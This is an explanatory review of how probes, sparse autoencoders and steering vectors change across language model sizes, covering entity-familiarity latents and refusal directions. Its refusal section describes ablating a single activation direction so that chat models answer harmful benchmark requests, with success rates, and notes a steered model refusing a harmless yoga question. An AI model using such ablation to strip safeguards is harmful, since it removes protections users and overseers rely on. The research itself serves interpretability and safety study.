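# How interpretability features and steering effects change with language model scale

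## Features, steering vectors and what it means for them to change with scale

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a language model represent. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To make each prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have found patterns in these activations that track recognisable things, such as whether a statement is true, whether a question names a well-known person, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Adding such a pattern to the activations, or removing it, can change what the model writes. For example, removing the right pattern makes a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.

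Most of these findings come from models with a few billion parameters, which are the weights a network learns in training. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, or scale. Companies deploy much larger models, so anyone who hopes to monitor or control a large model through its internal patterns needs to know whether a result at 2 billion parameters still holds at 70 billion. Researchers can test this by repeating the measurement at several sizes, but the effect of size is hard to isolate because much else changes from one model to the next.

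### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account of how these models work on the residual stream, a vector for each token that starts as a learned code for that token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their output to it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes this as h_next = h + F(h), where h is the stream at some layer and F is everything the layer computes. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

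The residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating every vector in it, and the weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything, so researchers look for directions instead. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

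*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neurons" only for the values that come out of the MLP's nonlinear function, and calls the coordinates of any other vector "dimensions". The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation here would change the result, and a single neuron is more likely to mean something by itself than a single dimension is. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) focuses on MLP activations for this reason.

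### Concepts as directions

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the model's activations encode. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions in activation space. If d is a unit vector in a feature's direction, the dot product h·d measures how much of that feature is present in the activation vector h. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. Work on a single concept requires only that the feature for that concept be approximately linear.

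Researchers use "linear" in more than one sense. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists three: a concept is the difference between the activations of two texts that differ only in that concept; a concept is a vector that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations; or a concept is the set of weights in a linear classifier that detects it. These three definitions need not give the same vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

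To compare directions from two models of different widths, researchers can measure how well each direction separates examples of the concept from non-examples, and how much the model's behaviour changes when they add or remove it. They can't check whether the vectors themselves match, because a direction in a 2,304-dimensional stream has no coordinates in common with one in a 4,608-dimensional stream.

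### Reading, finding and intervening

Reading is the least demanding method. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, h. Researchers train it by fitting weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for examples of the concept and negative otherwise. High accuracy on fresh examples means that the information is present and easy to read off, but not that the model uses it. Probes can also overstate what a model represents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ordinarily trained probes matched even random representations to the right labels, and it adds a penalty for complex probes to guard against this.

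A probe finds only what the researcher already had labels for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a second, separate network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, it has three steps:

- the encoder computes n scores, W_enc·(h − b);
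- the sparsity constraint, TopK, keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives a vector z;
- the decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec·z + b.

Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Each of the n entries of z is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. Researchers try to name a latent only after training, by looking at the texts on which it is active.

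In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction, b is zero, and k is 1. For h = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals h exactly. For h = (3, 5), the third latent again has the highest score, 5.8, and the decoder returns (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36. Real SAEs always leave some error of this kind.

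Intervening means changing h while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h' = h + a·d

If h = (2, 1, 0), d = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a = 5, steering gives h' = h + ad = (2, 4, 4), which raises the reading along d from 0.6 to 5.6. Ablation instead removes the direction, giving h' = h − (h·d)d = (2, 0.64, −0.48). This sets the reading along d to zero and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Steering shows whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation shows whether the behaviour depends on that direction.

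The vector to add can come from a probe or from an SAE. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), for example, steers with the decoder direction of a single SAE latent. The most common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). A researcher collects prompts with two answers each, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, records the activations for both, and averages the differences to get the steering vector. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) takes the logit (the model's raw score) of the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracts the logit of the other answer, and measures how much steering changes this difference.

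They did this on 36 multiple-choice datasets with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's model family, and the averages hid wide variation. Steering moved about a third of all test items the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Vectors for the same behaviour made from differently worded prompts steered about equally well, even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). A behaviour can therefore often be steered along any of several directions.

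A weak steering effect may therefore come from how the vector was made rather than from the model. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured steerability as a slope, the change in the logit gap per unit of a, in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best predictor of the slope was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the scatter of the activations within the two groups of examples. The correlation was 0.76 overall and held in the smaller and the larger model of each family. They also built artificial activations with a known true direction, and the same ratio tracked how closely CAA recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that these are correlations, but the results make it plausible that steering sometimes fails in a large model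 because the researcher's examples missed a good direction that the model does have.

### What else changes when a model gets bigger

Developers often release a model family in several sizes, and nearly every comparison across scale uses such a family. Each size is trained separately from its own random start, so a 27-billion-parameter model is not an enlarged copy of the 2-billion-parameter one. The developer usually changes several other things between sizes too. Larger models have a wider residual stream and more layers, and their training data and post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) may also differ.

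| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Training tokens | What else differs between sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300 billion at every size | Learning rate; proportions of width and depth |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | 2B and 9B learned from a larger model's predictions; 27B did not |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | Amount of data |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 0.6B to 32B | About 36 trillion | Learning rate and batch size; post-training method |

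Pythia comes closest to a controlled experiment. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023, *Pythia*) built it for research on scale and trained all eight sizes on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size. But the models' proportions don't change consistently with size, since the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and the 410-million-parameter model has 24. The same amount of text also works out to roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter at 70 million parameters and 25 at 12 billion. The high ratio hurts the small models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell in the later part of training at every size they studied below 410 million. A feature may therefore look stronger in the bigger Pythia models partly because the smallest ones had got worse late in training.

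Commercial ladders are much less controlled, because their models differ in training as well as size. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind trained the two smaller models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's predicted probabilities. It trained the largest from scratch, on more than six times as much text as the smallest. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that all the next generation's models were distilled, but the amount of text still rose sevenfold from the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter model. Alibaba's Qwen team kept the data constant but varied the post-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage process with reinforcement learning for the flagship models, while the dense models up to 14 billion parameters learned their assistant behaviour by imitating larger ones. If refusal works differently in Qwen3-14B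 and Qwen3-32B, the cause could be either size or post-training, and comparing models within the ladder can't establish which.

Differences between model sizes can also come from chance variation between training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues trained the five smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each with different random seeds. Models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and two of the ten runs at 410 million were clear outliers. Results from probes for grammar, sentiment and topic varied much less between seeds, and the probes scored higher as size increased. This is some reassurance about probe results, but only for very small models, and the experiment did not cover steering. Most model families offer one run per size, and many studies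 use three sizes, where unrelated results would fall into rising or falling order a third of the time by chance.

### Four things that can happen

Suppose a researcher has a direction for some feature in a small model and repeats the work up the ladder.

A feature may persist as models get larger. If it does, probes detect it about equally well at every size, and steering or ablating it changes behaviour by about the same amount. Showing persistence requires both observations, because a model can still encode a feature that no longer has much influence on its output.

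A steering vector's effect may weaken with scale, meaning that a comparable intervention has a smaller effect. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which interventions are comparable. In the toy example, a = 5 more than doubled the length of h. The same a would have very little effect in a model whose stream vectors have a length of 100, because each layer rescales the stream before reading it. This is why researchers state a as a fraction of the residual norm, the typical length of h. Layers also need to be matched by relative depth, since layer 14 is the midpoint of Qwen3-0.6B but less than a quarter of the way through Qwen3-32B.

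Some features appear only above a certain size. Below it, probes do no better than chance and no intervention along any candidate direction has the expected effect. The trap here is a small model that cannot do the task at all, because a model that guesses on every question has no behaviour for a direction to control. Training time can matter as much as size. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on certain tasks came to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text, but only in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, and only after 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A researcher who stopped at step 60,000 would have reported no effect at any size. (This was a finding about behaviour, with no direction involved, but the same could happen to a feature.)

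Finally, a feature may spread, so that the large model needs several directions to produce the same effect that one direction produces in the small model. A test of a single direction can't distinguish spreading from weakening, because that direction's effect shrinks in both cases. Researchers can tell them apart by ablating one direction, then two, then three, and counting how many it takes to reduce the behaviour to a fixed level.

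Spreading is a claim about directions in the residual stream, and it is easily confused with claims about more neurons or more SAE latents. A larger model may have more neurons simply because of its architecture. Pythia's residual stream widens from 512 to 5,120 dimensions, so with the usual four MLP neurons per dimension, each MLP layer grows from 2,048 neurons to 20,480. Whether a given feature involves more of them is a separate question about MLP activations. The number of SAE latents depends first on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Deleting the third latent from the toy SAE changes the reconstruction of the activation (3, 4), which had its own latent, to (0, 4) under the second latent, even though the model is the same. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 to 16 million latents, and a bigger dictionary tends to replace one broad latent with several narrow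 ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. So if a concept has one latent in a small model and twelve in a large one, the first thing to check is whether the two SAEs were the same size and reconstructed the activations equally well.

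## Recognising a familiar entity: Gemma 2, Pythia and larger models

A chat model asked about a person who doesn't exist may decline to answer or invent a biography. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that represents whether the model recognises the name, which would help explain which of the two happens. They worked mainly on the 2-billion-parameter (2B) and 9-billion-parameter (9B) Gemma 2 models and repeated the main steps on Llama 3.1 8B. Because one team used one method throughout, the results can be compared across scale, but only between two Gemma sizes.

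### Finding the latents

The entities were 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata also lists attributes of each entity, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. Ferrando and colleagues used templates to turn these into sentences for the model to complete, then checked its answers. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. Some labels will be wrong, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it knows nothing about, but the aim was only to get two reasonably distinct groups.

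They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, the first point at which the model has read the whole name. Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2, turned each of these vectors into latents. Every latent received a separation score:

s_known = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

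The score for detecting unknown entities, s_unknown, is the same difference with the sign reversed. Suppose a latent is active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones, so its known-entity score for players is 0.75. If it scores 0.6 for films, 0.7 for songs and 0.3 for cities, its overall score is the minimum, 0.3. This favours latents that work for every type of entity. After excluding latents active on more than 2% of random tokens, the researchers picked the best remaining latent across all layers, one for known entities and one for unknown entities.

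In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity latent was active on the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Separation scores in this model rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. The best latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama were also in the middle layers.

Famous names are more predictable strings of tokens than obscure ones, so the latents might only have tracked predictability. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text. In all three models, they found correlations of at most 0.07 between the latents' activity and the probability the model had given to the token. They also tested every model on the same 283 songs, released after the models' training data ended, which makes this test useful for comparing sizes. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53%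 of the songs in 2B and 55% in 9B, while the known-entity latent was active on 6% in 2B and 22% in 9B. Song titles are often ordinary phrases, so some may have occurred in the training text anyway, and 9B was trained on four times as much text as 2B.

### Steering refusals and attention

Gemma Scope's SAEs come from the base models, but Ferrando and colleagues used the directions they had found to steer the chat versions, which Google had trained to decline some questions they can't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and added a latent's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the instruction. The steering strength was 400 to 550, about twice the residual norm.

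In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types. Altering the weights so that no layer could write along this direction cut refusals sharply. Steering with the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, though it sometimes worked as expected. For example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when steered.

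Steering at twice the residual norm is a strong intervention, and the outcome depends on the strength chosen. Ferrando and colleagues show this by asking Gemma 2 2B where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At strengths from 200 to 400 it declined to answer or said it could find no information, at 500 it began describing him as a soccer player, and from 700 upwards most replies opened with stray characters. A low refusal rate at a single strength can therefore mean that the steering was either too weak or too strong.

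The results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama were similar but less pronounced. In Llama, the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals. Without steering, Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so the researchers also measured refusals on questions about known entities.

They then studied how the directions affect recall. In these models, early attention heads gather a name's meaning onto its last token, and later heads move attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Two heads in layers 18 and 20 of 2B move attributes this way for all four types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". Both heads attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered attention to the name even for known entities, and adding the known-entity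 direction raised it. An unfamiliar name may therefore lead to a refusal partly because the unknown-entity direction makes it harder for later heads to retrieve its attributes.

To check that these changes were not a side effect of steering in general, they compared each top latent with ten random ones at the same layer and strength.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
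| Unknown-entity latent active on new songs | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity latent active on new songs | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Refusals after adding the unknown-entity direction | Almost 100% | Raised, smaller effect | Raised, smaller effect |
| Known-entity latent raised attention more than a random latent | 10 of 10 tests | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown-entity latent lowered attention more than a random latent | 9 of 10 tests | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

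In 9B, the top-ranked unknown-entity latent beat the random ones in only 1 test out of 10, but the second-ranked latent did so in 9. The single success is therefore not good evidence that the feature loses influence with scale. The separation score ranks latents by how well they detect unknown entities, and the best detector in 9B was not the latent with the most effect on attention. The tests also used a steering strength of 100 in both Gemma models, without scaling it to each model's residual norm. The results for 2B and 9B agree well on detection and on the direction of the steering effects. The size of those effects differs, and at least part of that difference comes from which latent ranked first.

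### Recalling a particular fact

A model can recognise an entity without being able to recall everything about it. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one attribute and got at least one wrong for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their dataset. They therefore labelled single facts instead of entities, and tested whether a linear probe on the activations could predict, before the model generated any text, whether its answer would be correct.

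They started from 1,000 entities of each of four types, with football players in place of basketball players, and used four facts per type. A typical prompt was "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is". A fact counted as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if more were in the bottom 30%. This definition is generous, because an answer in 400th place counts as known although the model would almost never write it.

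| Model | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain over baseline | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.842 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.311 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.265 | 0.903 |

These results are on test data. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen known fact a higher score than a randomly chosen forgotten one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Based on the label counts, the baseline seems to be the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

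From Pythia 1.4B to 12B, the probes' accuracy falls, their AUC stays flat, and their gain over the baseline more than quadruples. The gain rises because the baseline, which always predicts "forgotten", becomes less accurate. Pythia 1.4B has forgotten about 80% of the facts, so the baseline is right about 80% of the time and even a perfect probe could add only 0.197. Pythia 12B has forgotten about 67%, so a perfect probe could add 0.326.

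A signal of constant quality would produce nearly the whole rise, because larger models know more of the facts. Suppose the probe's scores for known and forgotten facts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.85. Given each model's mix of labels, the best possible threshold would yield a gain of 0.045 at 1.4B, 0.074 at 6.9B and 0.120 at 12B. Tamoyan and colleagues measured gains of 0.028, 0.081 and 0.120.

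The order of the two Gemma models also depends on the metric. The 9B model is slightly ahead on AUC, but the 2B model is clearly ahead on gain because its known and forgotten facts are almost equally common. The gain can be largest when the two are balanced, so if larger models in a family knew steadily more of the facts, the gain would first rise and then fall, even if the probe worked equally well at every size.

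Tamoyan and colleagues report in their section on scaling that the gain grows steadily with model size, but they conclude that the signal requires a minimum model size and that its strength is not proportional to scale. The second reading is better because the three larger Pythia models differ in AUC by at most 0.015, while the standard deviations are about 0.05.

The evidence for a minimum size is that AUC is near chance at 70M parameters and good at 1.4B, with no measurement in between. It is also unclear what the 70M model lacks. Its "known" facts may be mostly common answers that would rank in the top 500 for any prompt, which would leave no real recall for a feature to predict. Among models that have the signal, family matters more than size. Gemma 2 2B has a higher AUC than Pythia 12B despite having a sixth of the parameters, though it was trained on more than six times as much text.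 Training length matters less than one might expect, since in Pythia 1.4B the signal appeared early in training and soon levelled off.

### Why each model needs its own labels

Both teams decided which entities counted as known by testing the model under study. This is more work than labelling the entities once, but using the same labels for every model can create a false trend across model sizes.

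In a hypothetical test of 100 names, a small model knows the 30 most famous and a large model knows the 60 most famous. Each has a latent that is active on exactly the names it knows, so each gets a perfect separation score of 1 when the names are labelled by what that model knows. If a researcher reuses the small model's labels for the large one, the large model's latent is active on all 30 "known" names but also on 30 of the 70 "unknown" ones, and its score drops to 1 − 30/70 = 0.57. If the researcher instead uses the large model's labels for both, the small model's latent is active on only half of the 60 "known" names and scores 0.5. The feature appears to weaken with scale in the first case and strengthen in the second, though both latents perfectly detect the names their own model knows.

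*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models could write out an entity's name from the internal vector that represents it. Larger models recovered more names, and the main factor was how often a name occurs in the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. The best models, including Pythia 6.9B, recovered up to 65% of the names exactly. A large model should therefore recover nearly all the names that a small one does, plus many others that are mostly rarer.

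In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) used the same labels for every Pythia size from 70M to 12B. They used probes to distinguish real people, companies and products from invented ones with similar-sounding names. They checked samples against the Pile and found support for the labels, as the median real entity occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented one at most twice. The probes performed better on larger models, with an AUC above 0.9 in those over 2 billion parameters. Even at 70M they did somewhat better than chance, whereas the fact-recall probe of Tamoyan and colleagues was close to chance at that size.

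That result is a fair measure of how well a probe can tell whether a name was in the training text, but it is weaker evidence that the recognition feature gets clearer with scale. A name may appear 112 times in a small model's training text without the model learning anything from it, and because the labels are fixed, this is scored as an error by the probe. The rise could come from larger models remembering more names, from a clearer signal for the names they do remember, or both.

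Separate labels also have a drawback, because each model then has a different test. A large model's unknown group consists of more obscure entities, and the ratio of known to unknown entities changes, which distorted the gain in Pythia. AUC removes the problem with the ratio. Including entities that no model can know, such as invented names or songs released after the training cutoff, helps with the difference in obscurity.

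### Familiarity as a matter of degree

Labelling entities only as known or unknown also hides degrees of familiarity. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) built a dataset of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, sorted into ten levels of popularity by Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented names. One reason for using finer levels was that in earlier work on Bielik, a Polish model family, activations separated famous entities from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.95 at every size from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, which left almost no room for a trend with size.

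Brzezinka trained probes on twelve models from four families to separate the most popular entities from invented ones. He then measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and popularity among the real entities (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In Bielik the correlation rose with size, from 0.35 at 1.5B to 0.57 at 11B. It was much weaker in Qwen3, at 0.08 for the 1.7B model and 0.11 for the 14B, and in Gemma 4, at 0.09 for both sizes. The strength of graded familiarity, and how much it grows with scale, therefore varied by model family.

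The families differ because of how much Polish text they trained on. The clearest evidence comes from the PLLuM models, which are existing models trained further on Polish. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in the one based on Mistral NeMo 12B and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the one based on Llama 3.1 8B. These gains came with no change in the number of parameters and were almost as large as the gain across the whole range of Bielik models. Brzezinka acknowledges that four families are a small sample, but these two before-and-after results don't depend on comparing families.

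The same dataset shows that models of similar size can differ widely in how often they answer correctly about the same entities. For the most popular tenth of entities, Bielik-11B answered correctly 68% of the time, PLLuM-12B 43% and Qwen3-14B 16%. Comparing model families therefore requires separate labels for each model, just as comparing sizes does.

Invented names may not look quite like real ones, so a probe could tell them apart partly by spelling. A classifier that saw only the letters of each name reached an AUC of 0.786 on this dataset. The probes on the largest model in each family reached 0.859 to 0.934, so they picked up more than spelling, but by less than a comparison with chance (0.5) suggests. The invented names that Srinivas and colleagues used with Pythia may have the same problem.

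### From recognition to refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic describes as its lightweight production model. They used circuit tracing, a method that links features into chains and shows which features excite or suppress others. In their account, the model declines by default because "can't answer" features are active unless features for a known entity, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude at first declined a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made up plausible details about him when the researchers activated the signals for familiarity.

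The Gemma 2 experiments showed that an unknown-entity direction can cause refusals. The Haiku study adds that recognising an entity switches off a default refusal, which suggests how some invented answers arise. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact requested. This is probably common, since more than half of the entities that Tamoyan and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 2B were partly known in this way. The Haiku study also shows that this kind of feature matters in a commercial product, but it can't be used to measure a trend with scale because Anthropic hasn't published the model's parameter count.

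In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity direction barely reduced refusals, which fits poorly with the idea that recognition controls whether the model refuses. Results from the newer Gemma-4-12B fit that idea better. Brzezinka took the model's average activations on 42 well-known athletes, subtracted the average on obscure and invented ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 30 during generation. Steering towards "familiar" reduced refusals on the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Steering the other way raised refusals on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal and mostly garbled the text.

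The steering vectors added were also much smaller than those in Gemma 2. Brzezinka states strength relative to the typical size of one coordinate of the residual stream, which has 3,840 coordinates in this model. The strength of 8 that ended refusals is therefore 8/√3840, or about 13% of the residual norm, and the strength of 24 that made refusal universal is about 39%. Ferrando and colleagues used roughly 200% in Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer, because the methods also differed. The Gemma-4 intervention acted at every position instead of a few, and its direction came from the same athletes he tested it on, whereas the Gemma 2 directions came from SAEs trained on general text.

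The test also could not be repeated in another model, because only Gemma-4-12B ever refused. In a wider test of the largest model in each family, Gemma-4-12B refused in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities and 246 of 400 about invented ones. It refused far more often for people (52 to 64%) than for cities (3%). Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B refused in none of their 1,600 answers each, although probes could detect familiarity in all three. A study that measured steering only by its effect on refusals could not have found the feature in those models.

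The Pythia models, which have no assistant training, show a similar gap. Srinivas and colleagues found that the models usually named a specific place or company even when the subject was invented and a vaguer answer would have been true. This preference grew with model size, over the same range in which the probes got better at distinguishing real names from invented ones.

Even in Gemma-4-12B, the familiarity direction differs from the direction for refusing. Brzezinka extracted a second direction at layer 44 from the difference between questions the model refused and questions it answered. Its cosine similarity with the familiarity direction was only −0.14. Steering against the layer-44 direction cut refusals on invented athletes from 64% to 31%, but steering along it did not make the model refuse questions about famous ones.

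## Refusal: one direction or many as models grow

The unknown-entity refusals in the last section came from missing knowledge. Chat models also refuse requests they could answer, because their developers trained them to turn down harmful ones. In 2024, researchers found a single direction that controlled this behaviour in every model they tested, up to 72 billion parameters. Later work found several directions, and some of it suggests larger models have more.

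### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B), Yi (6B and 34B), Gemma (2B and 7B), Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B). For each model they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, which gave a set of candidate directions, and kept the one that worked best. Ablating it sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

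"Mediated by a single direction" summarizes these two results. In each model, removing a particular direction mostly stops refusals, and adding it causes them. The experiments did not test whether it is the only such direction, and a model with ten of them would have given the same result.

Arditi and colleagues also measured how often six of the models answered 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, after the direction was removed. Before that, the Llama 2 models had answered almost none of the requests and the Qwen models 7 to 10%. The system prompt in the table is the standing instruction a developer places before every conversation.

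| Model | Answered, with default system prompt | Answered, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the default system prompt, the effect in Llama 2 falls by a factor of five from 7B to 70B. Without it, the fall is much smaller and ends at 13B. In Qwen, the direction works about equally well at 7B and 72B, with or without the prompt. Most of the decline in Llama 2 therefore depends on the system prompt, and anyone who had tested only that family with its default prompt would have reported that the refusal direction weakens steeply with scale. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues doubt that its wording is the whole explanation and suggest that the two families may respond differently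 to system prompts in general.

The selection step may slightly favour large models, since a deeper model has more candidate directions. Even so, the Qwen results are good evidence that a 72B model can have a refusal direction as effective as a 7B model's.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions that pass the same two tests. They used optimisation to find them, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests, and then searched for whole regions of such directions. The regions have the shape of a cone. Given N unit vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, the cone contains every direction

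r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors, this is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Every direction in the cone should control refusal by itself. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

They then compared Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes by sampling 256 directions from each cone and ablating them one at a time. As they added dimensions to the cones, the least effective sampled direction became weaker at every model size, but this happened faster in the smaller models. They conclude that larger models appear to support higher-dimensional cones. They suggest that this is because larger models have a wider residual stream (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model), which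 leaves room for more directions at right angles to one another.

This finding differs from spreading, because any one direction in a five-dimensional cone is still enough. A bigger cone gives a researcher more directions to choose from and is compatible with the flat Qwen results of Arditi and colleagues.

Wider models may have bigger cones because the optimiser has more numbers to adjust, and so more ways to satisfy the same conditions. Five directions take 7,680 numbers to specify in the 1.5B model and 25,600 in the 14B model. Lack of room does not explain the difference, since the 1.5B model's residual stream has a width of 1,536 and can already hold 1,536 directions at right angles. If the extra numbers are the reason, wider models would have bigger cones for any behaviour, whether or not they handle refusal differently.

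A cone of refusal directions can appear even when the model uses only one direction. Suppose a model refuses according to its reading along a unit vector r, and a researcher ablates another direction whose cosine with r is ρ. If the refusal signal lies along r, a share of 1 − ρ² remains. For orthogonal directions, the values of ρ² add up to at most 1, so among any four, at least one has a ρ² of 0.25 or less, and ablating it leaves at least three quarters of the signal. If losing a quarter is enough to make the model answer, all four can pass the ablation test even though the model uses only r. If a larger loss is needed and all four still pass, they must be affecting something besides the signal along r. This calculation doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream.

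Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that directions at right angles need not be independent. They constructed a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-of-means one and found that ablating either reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers, because those layers take the ablated activations as input. They therefore called two directions representationally independent only if ablating one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this stricter condition, though each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together removed more refusals than ablating the difference-of-means direction did.

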